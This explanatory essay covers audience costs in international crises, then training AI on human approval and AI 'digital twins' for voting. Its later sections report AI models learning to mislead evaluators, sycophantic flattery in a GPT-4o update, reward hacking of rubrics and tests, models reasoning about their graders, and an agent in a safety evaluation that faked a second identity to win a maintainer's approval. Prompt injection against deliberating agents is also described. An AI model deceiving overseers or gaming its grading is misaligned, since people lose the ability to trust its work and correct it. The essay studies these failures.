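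The worked example shows how misleading the record could be. Of 100 irresolute leaders with private forecasts, 50 face the low audience cost and bluff. If the opponent yields half the time, 25 of them have to back down. A historian studying those 25 retreats would put the average audience cost at 2, although the average for all 100 leaders is 6. Without forecasts, none would have bluffed, and the historian would have had no retreats to study. As with Friedrich's anticipated reactions, a lack of visible punishment is poor evidence that leaders don't fear it.

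Leaders consider how voters will react to events abroad. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, cite White House tapes from 1971 on which Henry Kissinger advised Richard Nixon to delay the end of the Vietnam War, so that any bad results would come too late to affect the 1972 election. They also describe a study by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who found that democratic leaders could not expect to stay in office longer after winning a war than after losing one. This may be because voters care little about foreign affairs, or because leaders fight only the wars they can win or can lose without much political damage.

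### Asking voters about imaginary crises

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers can randomly assign whether a hypothetical president backs down. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of this kind, using survey experiments that found audience costs across a wide range of conditions.

His experiments did not compare the support a leader loses by backing down with the support she loses by going to war. A leader who would lose even more support by fighting could still back down, so her threats would not be very credible. Trager and Vavreck made this comparison. In their second experiment, 2,500 Americans read about a foreign government that had massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour. Each person read only one version of what happened next, then judged how the president had handled it.

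| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to protect the smaller country, then did nothing when the invasion came | 24% |
| Said the United States would stay out, and did | 35% |
| Promised protection, fought for a year and failed, with over 4,000 American deaths | 40% |
| Promised protection, fought for a year and succeeded, with the same number of deaths | 55% |

Approval was highest when the threat worked and the foreign government withdrew, though not significantly higher than after a successful war. A president who had made a specific promise had higher approval after fighting and losing than after breaking it. If leaders care about approval as much as this implies, voters can make a threat very credible but can also push a president into a hopeless war.

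The president's wording also affected approval. In an earlier experiment by Trager and Vavreck with 10,400 people, 40% approved of a president who stayed out. Approval fell to 25% for a president who said the United States would "not tolerate" the invasion and then did nothing, and to 16% for one who had said the military would protect the smaller country. Presidents can therefore choose how much approval they risk when they make a threat. Leaders who could test many versions of a threat on simulated voters might look for one that sounds firm abroad but would lose them little approval at home if they backed down. Explaining a retreat by saying that force was not in the national interest did not improve approval, though the experiment tested only one such explanation.

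These experiments measure respondents' first reactions to a few sentences. In a real crisis, voters would hear from the opposition, the press and the president for weeks, and might forget the matter by the next election.

Audience costs also work as a signal only if the other side notices them. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) tested this with 1,404 people in the United States, who took the part of the public in the country receiving the threat. Participants correctly expected the foreign leader to face audience costs for backing down. They expected these costs to be about the same for a dictator as for a democratic leader, and found the two equally credible. However, a government deciding whether to call a bluff will have better information and more at stake than ordinary Americans in a study.

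### What leaders did in real crises

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

- Leaders seldom make threats that commit them to anything definite, because they want to keep their options open.
- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether the leader has been consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.
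- Voters who care about national honour will resent a humiliation whether or not the leader made a threat first.
- Authoritarian governments that receive threats from democracies don't think about audience costs in the way the theory assumes.

Some of this agrees with the experiments. Leaders who expect to be punished for abandoning a specific threat should avoid making one, and the Eisenhower administration did promise to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Baum (2004) argues in *Going Private* that presidents often keep a dispute out of public view when the stakes are modest. But avoiding clear threats also means that foreign governments learn less from real threats than Fearon's model implies, because a vague threat is easier to back down from.

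Snyder and Borghard's second reason is harder to reconcile with the theory. The few audience costs they found arose where the public already wanted a hard line and had pressed the leader to make the threat. Such a leader would have lost support for being soft in any case, so we can't tell how much of the punishment was for breaking her word. The experiments can separate the two, since people approved less of a president who threatened and then retreated than of one who stayed out from the start, even though the smaller country fared the same in both cases. Consistency seems to affect approval when people read about it in isolation, but the historical cases suggest that it matters much less when voters also consider everything else they know.

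Democracies may not have the advantage that Fearon expected, either. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, points out that a dictator may also answer to people who can remove him, such as senior party members or generals. They can impose audience costs if they can act together, if they disapprove of backing down, and if foreigners can see that his position is at risk. Weeks found that democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies in signalling their resolve. If that is right, an opponent would learn little about many dictators from a forecast of mass opinion, and would do better to study the few dozen people whose approval keeps each one in power.

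### Estimating costs that nobody paid

Researchers can also get around the selection problem by inferring audience costs from everything countries do in disputes, including the times they don't retreat. They model how countries behave when they anticipate each other's moves, then find the audience costs that would make the observed pattern of threats, attacks and retreats most likely. A country that keeps standing firm when retreat looks attractive probably faces high audience costs.

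Using this method, Kurizaki and Whang found in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015) that leaders of many kinds of regime face audience costs, but that democratic leaders face larger ones, sometimes large enough to make war preferable to a concession. However, their model assumed that audience costs rise or fall steadily with how democratic a country is.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, dropped that assumption and estimated a separate cost for each country from monthly records of disputes between 1993 and 2007. They then calculated what would happen if the costs were higher. They did this for every pair of countries, usually counting each pair once from each side:

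- In 81% of cases, a country with higher audience costs would start more disputes, because it could expect its opponent to give way.
- In 78%, it would stand firm more often, and in 75% its opponent would back down more often.
- In two thirds, the pair would nonetheless spend less time in disputes in the long run, since other countries would be warier of provoking it.
- If both countries' costs rose by the same amount, 80% of pairs would be more peaceful.

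Whether a country was a democracy only roughly predicted its audience costs. A free press raised them, while having a long-standing rival lowered them, perhaps because voters give a leader more leeway against an old enemy. Democracies with rivals had audience costs similar to those of autocracies, such as China, that have legal procedures for removing a leader.

These estimates depend on the model being right. They count anything a country loses by backing down first, which could include the loss of honour that Snyder and Borghard would treat separately. The model also assumes that both sides know what each would lose by retreating, as they would with a public forecast, so it can't be used to study cases where a leader knows more about her own voters than her opponent does.

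Sawada and colleagues reviewed the research up to 2026 and found a good deal of evidence that audience costs exist, but less evidence that they are usually large enough to commit a leader to fight.

### Should voters punish a retreat?

It isn't obvious why sensible voters would punish a leader for a failed bluff. Schultz (1999) noted that, as any poker player knows, bluffing can be a good strategy. Voters may also be relieved to have avoided a war. Fearon argued that voters would want to commit to punishing retreats because this makes their leader's threats more credible. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, objects that wanting a commitment doesn't make it believable. A leader who shares her voters' aims has done what they would have done in her place, so they have no reason to remove her afterwards.

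Slantchev argues that voters' threat to punish a leader for backing down is credible only if backing down reveals something bad about the leader. He discusses a model by Alastair Smith in which competent leaders expect to do well if they carry out a threat, so backing down makes a leader look incompetent. But no leader in that model ever makes a threat and then backs down, so the model doesn't determine what voters would conclude if one did, and Smith assumes they would think the worst of the leader.

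In Slantchev's model, voters need to find out whether the leader's policy was bad, but they learn too little from the government and the opposition, which both have reasons to mislead them. A free press helps voters even if it is sometimes wrong or biased. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's estimates support this part of the theory.

Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, calculate how voters should reward and punish leaders if voters care only about what the country gains and the damage a war would do. The leader knows her country's chance of winning a war, but her voters and the foreign government do not. If only confident leaders start crises, the foreign government will offer them generous settlements. Those offers tempt less confident leaders to start crises too. To deter those leaders, voters should always be less willing to re-elect a leader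 who starts a crisis and settles than one who does not start one.

Whether voters should also prefer a leader who fights to one who settles depends on how damaging a war would be. If it would do little damage, they should favour a leader who settles, to offset the leader's own readiness to fight. If it would be very damaging, they should favour one who fights, because this strengthens the leader's bargaining position so much that the foreign government always offers enough to avoid a war.

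The Americans in Trager and Vavreck's experiment ranked backing down below both staying out and fighting, as Ashworth and Ramsay recommend for costly wars. They may simply have disliked a broken promise, without following Ashworth and Ramsay's reasoning. All leaders in Ashworth and Ramsay's model are equally good, which avoids Fearon's later objection that voters would be tempted to keep a leader who seemed better than her challenger.

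### Forecasting the reaction to a crisis

No published study up to late 2026 appears to have tested whether AI can forecast how a public will react when its leader backs down in a crisis. Language models have predicted the results of many survey experiments well, and most direct evidence on audience costs comes from such experiments. A leader's staff could therefore probably get a fair forecast of how people would react to a short description of a retreat, but it is unknown whether that forecast would be accurate in a real crisis.

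The closest work studies public reactions other than voters' response to a leader who backs down. *Augur* (2026) describes a system that simulates how people will respond to changes in products and policies. In 16 past cases, it anticipated between 67% and 90% of the concerns people raised, depending on which judge did the rating. But predicting complaints does not show how many votes a leader would lose. *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator* (2026) uses a population of AI agents to reproduce how events shift American opinion of China. It does not model how voters would judge a president who gave way to China.

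The recent war with Iran shows why such forecasts would be hard to make. In *How AI Can Help Fix Polling*, an article in Campaigns & Elections, Johannes Lang of the Harvard Kennedy School reports that only about 30% to 40% of Americans supported the attack. Yet in one poll a majority said they would not accept a peace that left the Iranian government in place. In another, two thirds gave priority to low petrol prices, and just as many said it was important to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. A president could not easily tell from these answers whether voters would punish or welcome a compromise. Lang suggests using AI to run war games with ordinary citizens, who seldom take part in them now, to learn how they would react to future crises.

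Leaders may also ask AI how to act on a forecast. For *The Prompt War* (2025), Chupilkin asked a small OpenAI model 64,000 times whether to order a military intervention, varying the facts it was given. Raising domestic support from 25% to 65% increased the model's average score in favour of intervening by about 26 points out of 100. That was slightly more than the effect of raising the chance of victory from 30% or less to at least 70%, and several times the effect of high civilian casualties. The same two factors mostly had the largest effects in other models of that generation, although those models differed widely in how strongly they favoured intervening. Newer models may behave differently. But a leader who relied on systems like these for both her forecast and her advice could go to war because the forecast had overstated her support.

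## AI systems trained on human approval

Developers train most chatbots to write answers that a reward model predicts people will like. This training shaped much of the behaviour of the language models that Chupilkin questioned about military intervention.

### How the training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the steps:

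1. The developer collects prompts, and the language model writes several answers to each.
2. People compare the answers and choose the ones they prefer.
3. The developer trains a reward model to score answers in a way that predicts those choices.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

Reward models usually turn scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula:

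P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. With a two-point lead, the prediction rises to 88%. Nobody has to read the answers in the fourth step, so the developer can optimize against far more predicted judgements than it could buy from real people.

The method can work very well. The same paper cites a 2022 result in which human raters preferred a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), to one with 175 billion that had no comparable training.

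### Too much of a good score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how training on human approval goes wrong, and the version here adds details to it. A chatbot gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and a poor one with a long apology 2% of the time. Careful readers would accept these answers 90%, 60% and 40% of the time. The reward model has accidentally learned to reward apologies, as happened in a case described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026). It scores the three answers 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

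The reward model looks accurate at first because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the apology rarely appears. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score ÷ λ) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A smaller λ means stronger optimization.

| Optimization | Average score | Answers readers would accept | Share of apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 74% | 2% |
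| λ = 0.1 | 0.53 | 82% | 9% |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 78% | 23% |
| λ = 0.02 | 0.63 | 47% | 86% |

The reward model's score rises throughout training, but the quality of the answers rises and then falls. Training at first mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, but later it replaces good answers with apologies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, more generally, a reward model that predicts people's choices well on the original answers may fail on the different answers that training produces.

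Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the public. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models to predict its labels. They then optimized against a small model and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true quality.

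One way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest predicted score. For this method, they found that true quality followed a simple curve:

quality gain = d × (α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain is 0.83 with 10 answers and peaks at 1.00 with about 150. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit in a later test with 60,000.

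Random errors alone would not normally cause the fall in quality. If each score were true quality plus ordinary, independent noise, answers with higher scores would always be better on average, though the difference in quality would be smaller than the difference in scores. The mayor who picked the best of ten forecasts was disappointed for this reason, but she did no worse than if she had picked at random. Quality falls when the reward model makes errors that optimization can exploit, such as overrating answers that contain apologies.

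Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but in these experiments the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warned that other settings might give a different result.

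### More data and newer methods

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how much more a developer can improve quality by collecting more comparisons. They again used an AI judge instead of people, this time a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable gain in quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

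That is very slow growth. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, then starting from 600 comparisons, 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons. Growth is this slow because training resembles picking the best of many random draws. The tallest of 1,000 people is typically only a little taller than the tallest of 100. Aouad and colleagues also prove that the distance a developer lets the model move from its starting point should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

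The pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, but for the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted the noisy results very slightly better than the square root of a logarithm. They tested ways of selecting and reweighting existing answers, and left real human preferences and full training for later work.

Other recent experiments show the same divergence in full training runs. Some developers now score answers against a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should do. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics reached 31.2% on a separate, harder medical test after about 240 steps. That score then fell while its training score kept rising, reaching 72%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an AI agent that answered questions by searching for information got separate credit for searching a lot, citing sources and using the right format.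 As the agent learned to earn this credit, its training score rose to about 0.50, but its accuracy on questions kept out of training fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

The problem also occurs without a reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that a method that trains the language model directly on people's choices follows the same curve, sometimes before completing one pass through the data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern across training methods and model sizes.

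An imperfect reward model can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still right and choosing the top answer is safe. It cites research in which quality could also rise without limit, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A developer therefore can't tell from the size of a reward model's errors alone whether more training will help.

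### When people approve of wrong answers

In all these experiments, the harm was a gap between the reward model's judgments and those of a better judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people still notice the damage when they read the answers themselves.

The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge whether the output was correct, with bonuses for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten. None of them knew whether a model had produced an output before or after the training.

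| Task and training target | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | Share of all judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot website | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

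Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change in correctness in the second row as −1.8 points. In the top row, training raised wrong answers' chance of approval by about as much as the forecasting tool raised poor officials' chance in the first worked example, from 40% to 60%. Evaluators also ended up wrong more than half the time.

Wen and colleagues found that the reading model became better at inventing or selecting evidence and at keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Its faulty programs often passed these tests, although the tests were not used in training.

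The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness instead, the models also got better at the task and misled people much less, so the training method itself was sound. The models were small, and experts with more time might have done better, but people who rate chatbot answers for a living usually have limited time too.

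*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off in later tests. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its answers got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

Flattery is a simpler way to win approval. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes Sharma and colleagues' finding that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's existing beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. Officials pander when they tell voters what they already think, and a reward model can learn to give high scores to the same behavior without anyone intending it.

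### Leaderboards ranked by votes

The votes in the second row of the table came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two models and choose the better one. The site turns the votes into public ratings using a system borrowed from chess, in which a 100-point lead means a model should win about 64% of comparisons.

Wen and colleagues point out that companies use Arena ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their models, although the voters are often anonymous and untrained, and often vote within a minute. Strangers' votes are useful because voters bring their own questions, and no developer could think of every question people ask. But when a developer trains a model on the same kind of votes that the leaderboard counts, a higher rating may show only that the model suits these voters better. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on Arena votes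 won more approval from a different group of people, on a task where they could misjudge its answers, but it did not get more answers right.

Developers could also gain from testing several versions. If a company privately tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the highest-rated one, its rating will probably be too high, as the best of the mayor's ten forecasts was. A company that has the money to test more versions gets a more inflated rating, much as sellers who are better at gaming the system rank higher than their quality deserves.

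Better models still tend to win more votes, so a large lead on a leaderboard is some evidence of quality. A small lead is much weaker evidence when both companies train on votes.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun flattering users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

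The update had added a training signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI didn't describe retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested this explanation more directly.

Before the full release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Most of its automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

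The trial measured real approval, so the problem was not only that a reward model had predicted people's reactions badly. Users were judging one conversation at a time, and someone who enjoys praise for a bad business plan may need months to find out that the praise was wrong. Students who rate a professor before taking the next course have the same difficulty. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

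### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closest to directly testing what happens when someone trains an AI system to win votes. El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters.

For the election task, each model read the biography of a real congressional candidate and wrote two short campaign statements. A larger model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 voters, who gave their thoughts and picked the statement they preferred. El and Zou trained the model that wrote the statements on the majority's choice. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the voters' thoughts. They trained on 1,024 candidates and tested on 1,024 others. The other two tasks worked the same way, with sales pitches for Amazon products and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to their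 sources.

The gains were modest. The trained models beat the untrained ones in 52% to 55% of election contests, 50% to 56% of sales contests and 52% to 58% of social media contests. A 50% win rate would mean no improvement. GPT-4o then checked all the messages for harms.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
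| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaign messages | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
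| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary reports relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute increases. Its "22.3% more disinformation" in elections is Qwen's rise from 5.70% to 6.97%, or about 13 more messages in 1,024. The summary pairs this with a 4.9% gain in vote share, but that gain was Llama's, and Qwen gained 2.4 points under the same training. For sales, the summary combines the gain from one training method with the harm from the other.

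A difference of 13 messages could easily be chance. El and Zou repeated each check three times, which measures how consistent the checker was but not how much the result would have changed with another set of candidates. The number of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49, an increase too large to dismiss as chance. But disinformation in Llama's posts fell by more than a quarter, even though the posts became more popular.

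The checks were also crude. "Disinformation" meant any number that wasn't in the source, so a false claim without a number didn't count. In one post, the trained model gave the death toll from a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. "Populism" meant charged phrases such as "take back". People who checked 100 of the labels mostly agreed with them, but they used the same definitions.

The paper's examples of its simulated public are fictional characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, so El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language still rose by an average of 19% in relative terms, and misrepresentation by 18%. Disinformation in campaign messages didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

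El and Zou did check one result with real people, showing 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. Participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated rate. The p-value is very small, but its calculation treats the choices as independent, although they came from only 38 people and 49 pairs. The result makes it likely that a model trained on simulated buyers can persuade real ones. No real voters judged the campaign messages, and El and Zou accept that real audiences might know enough to punish invented facts.

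If the results do apply to elections, competition could make the effects worse. A candidate would gain a few points if only she used a trained model, but if both candidates used the same one, neither would gain anything and voters would get the extra invented figures from both sides. One obstacle already exists, since OpenAI's system blocked El and Zou from training its model on the election task, though it allowed the sales and social media tasks.

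### Models that reason about their graders

None of these models had to detect that anyone was grading it, but newer models sometimes do. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made this a theme of his Hinton Lectures in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his warning that AI systems are learning to game the grading process because training rewards high scores rather than real help. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they infer the evaluator wants.

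Christiano's main example came from a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent trying to complete a challenge posted malicious code on the software site GitHub, and the project's maintainer resisted. The agent then created a second identity, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. The maintainer's approval was supposed to be a check on the code, and the agent faked public support to get it. One case can't show that training on approval caused this, since an agent trained only to complete tasks might also learn to deceive anyone in its way.

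A model can take its score into account without gaming it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing code that only passes the tests. The model works out that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the task properly. Its record is then identical to that of a model that never considered cheating. Maskin and Tirole's officials with the wrong goals also chose the right policy when they knew that voters would see the result. In both cases, good conduct reveals little about how the model or official would behave unobserved.

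Researchers can look for the difference directly in AI models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader. It applies the test to four stages in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and cites earlier work that found the model reasoned more about its grader as training went on.

### Repairs and their limits

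The simplest fix is to reward outcomes that a computer can check, such as whether an answer matches a known one. Wen and colleagues' models improved when rewarded this way. But the check has to cover what matters. Their programming model learned to pass two simple tests without learning to write correct programs, and the search agent in *What Broke & Why* earned credit for its citations while its answers got worse. Many requests, such as those for advice on a difficult conversation, also have no answer that a computer could check.

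Developers can also keep some evaluators out of the training. A separate measure of accuracy exposed the search agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing finished systems on held-out human judgements and on prompts designed to make them fail. Such evaluators help only if their mistakes differ from those in the training data. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were fooled even though they had no part in the training, because they took the same shortcuts as the people whose judgements had shaped it. A held-out measure also becomes less reliable if the developer keeps choosing whichever version does best on it.

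Another approach is to make the target harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out parts of the rubric during training, so that a model can't rely on satisfying a fixed list. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model as the language model changes, which should help it score answers it has never seen. Neither method would correct a preference that people really have, such as a liking for flattery.

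Wen and colleagues list several methods for helping human judges, in which AI breaks a task into smaller parts, writes test cases, criticizes an answer or argues against another AI in front of the judge. They note that researchers had seldom tried these methods on errors subtle enough to mislead people. An AI critic trained on the judges' approval could also learn to sound convincing, so someone would have to check whether its criticisms were correct.

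A more radical idea is to approve plans rather than results. Suppose a city uses an AI agent to reduce complaints about buses. An agent rewarded for the result might learn to make the complaint form harder to find. If the developer instead rewards each step based on whether an overseer thinks beforehand that it is sensible, the agent gets no extra reward when a trick later lowers the number of complaints.

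This reverses the lesson from Prat's model, where judging results was better because an expert judged on her actions had reason to do what her employer expected. The better choice depends on whether results are easier to fake than plans. Approving plans also limits the agent to what its overseer can recognize as good. If the agent could choose the right plan 90% of the time but the overseer only 75% of the time, training it to match her approval would lower its accuracy towards 75%. It could also learn to make bad plans sound good.

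In an interview introduced by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano said that fixing exploits and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he thought that no single current approach had a better than even chance of keeping AI under control once it far surpassed people. This is one expert's judgement about systems that don't exist yet, but he has more reason than most to defend training on human approval, which he helped to invent.

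### Retraining and re-election

A developer has several advantages over a voter. It can train the same model with and without thumbs-up data and compare the results. Alt and colleagues needed half a century of changes in American term limits to make a similar comparison between governors. A developer can also put the same question to a new model and an old one, and restore the old one if the new one disappoints, as OpenAI did in about a day. Voters see each term of office only once, and a city can't quickly undo a school merger.

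Unlike voters and Frankel and Kartik's competing buyers, a developer can also bind itself by setting the weight of user votes before training starts and not changing it afterward.

However, optimization is much stronger in AI training than in politics. On Gao and colleagues' curve, quality kept rising up to about 150 options, so a mayor who picks the best of ten would stop before the peak. A model may go through hundreds of training steps, each pushing it towards a higher score, and can end up past its peak, as the one trained on medical rubrics did. Retraining also makes past approval less useful for predicting behavior. An official's honesty usually lasts from one term to the next, so voters can partly predict what she will do from her record, but an update can change a chatbot's character overnight. Users who had trusted GPT-4o for months had little reason to expect the flattery they got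 in April 2025.

Users are in much the same position as voters. They can't rerun the training, they see only the version the company gives them, and they can complain or leave. The company can do much more, but only if it looks for evidence besides users' approval and is willing to act on it. OpenAI had both the favourable votes and the testers' doubts before it released the update.

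## Could a forecast replace the vote?

AI developers already use predictions in place of most human judgements, since nobody reads most of the answers that a reward model scores during training. A city could do the same with its voters if the mayor's staff could forecast any vote to within a percentage point. The mayor would then learn almost nothing about public opinion from holding the vote, and skipping it would save money and everyone's time.

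### Software that votes for its owner

César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed something close to this in a 2018 talk. His website, *Augmented Democracy*, describes using digital twins to let people take part directly in many decisions. Each citizen would have a twin that learns her views, then advises her or votes on her behalf. Parties offer policies in bundles, so a voter who prefers one party's plans for schools and another's for taxes has to give up one of them. Digital twins could vote on each policy separately, which few people have time to do themselves.

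Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested how accurately language models could predict people's political preferences. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers had used a website to choose between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with details such as age, education and political leaning, then had the models predict the choices of the other half.

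The best model was right 77% of the time, and three others were right about 70% of the time. The baseline was a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

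The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding a model's predictions for another fifth of the volunteers raised that share to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 points. The volunteers were not a cross-section of Brazil, so these figures don't show how well the models would predict a national vote.

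In the main test, the models had data on a person's traits but not on her earlier choices. Their predictions were therefore closer to a pollster's estimate for people like her than to the judgment of a personal representative.

Twins that are 77% accurate might predict a citywide vote correctly, depending on who they misread. Suppose 53% of residents support the school merger. If the twins misread 23% of supporters and 23% of opponents, the merger gets 51.6% of their votes and still passes. If they misread 27% of supporters and 19% of opponents, they are still right 77% of the time, but the merger gets only 47.6% and fails. Uneven errors are likely, since all six models predicted liberals and university graduates better than other people. Some models often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models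 were not ready to use in such a system. Newer models are far more capable, but synthetic respondents still do badly on unfamiliar questions.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) extends the work from citizens to parties. He builds an agent for each of a set of Swiss lawmakers from their legislative records, then has agents from the same party deliberate, to see whether their joint statements cover more of the party's range of views than its official communications do. He also studies prompt injection, in which a contribution to a debate contains instructions for the software running it, which could make the software amplify one view or omit another. He finds that models that reason before answering resist these attacks better. People can be manipulated too, but an attack that works on one agent may work on every agent built on the same model.

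Swissinfo describes a more cautious proposal. Digital twins would vote first in a referendum, and their result would be public but not binding. After a debate, citizens would vote themselves and could change their twin's choice. This keeps the real vote, although publishing the first result could sway the second. If most people accept their twin's choice, the second vote will also add much less new information than its turnout would suggest.

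Voters have shown little enthusiasm for handing power over completely to AI. Gudiño and colleagues report that an "AI mayor" candidate in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

### Rulers who can't trust applause

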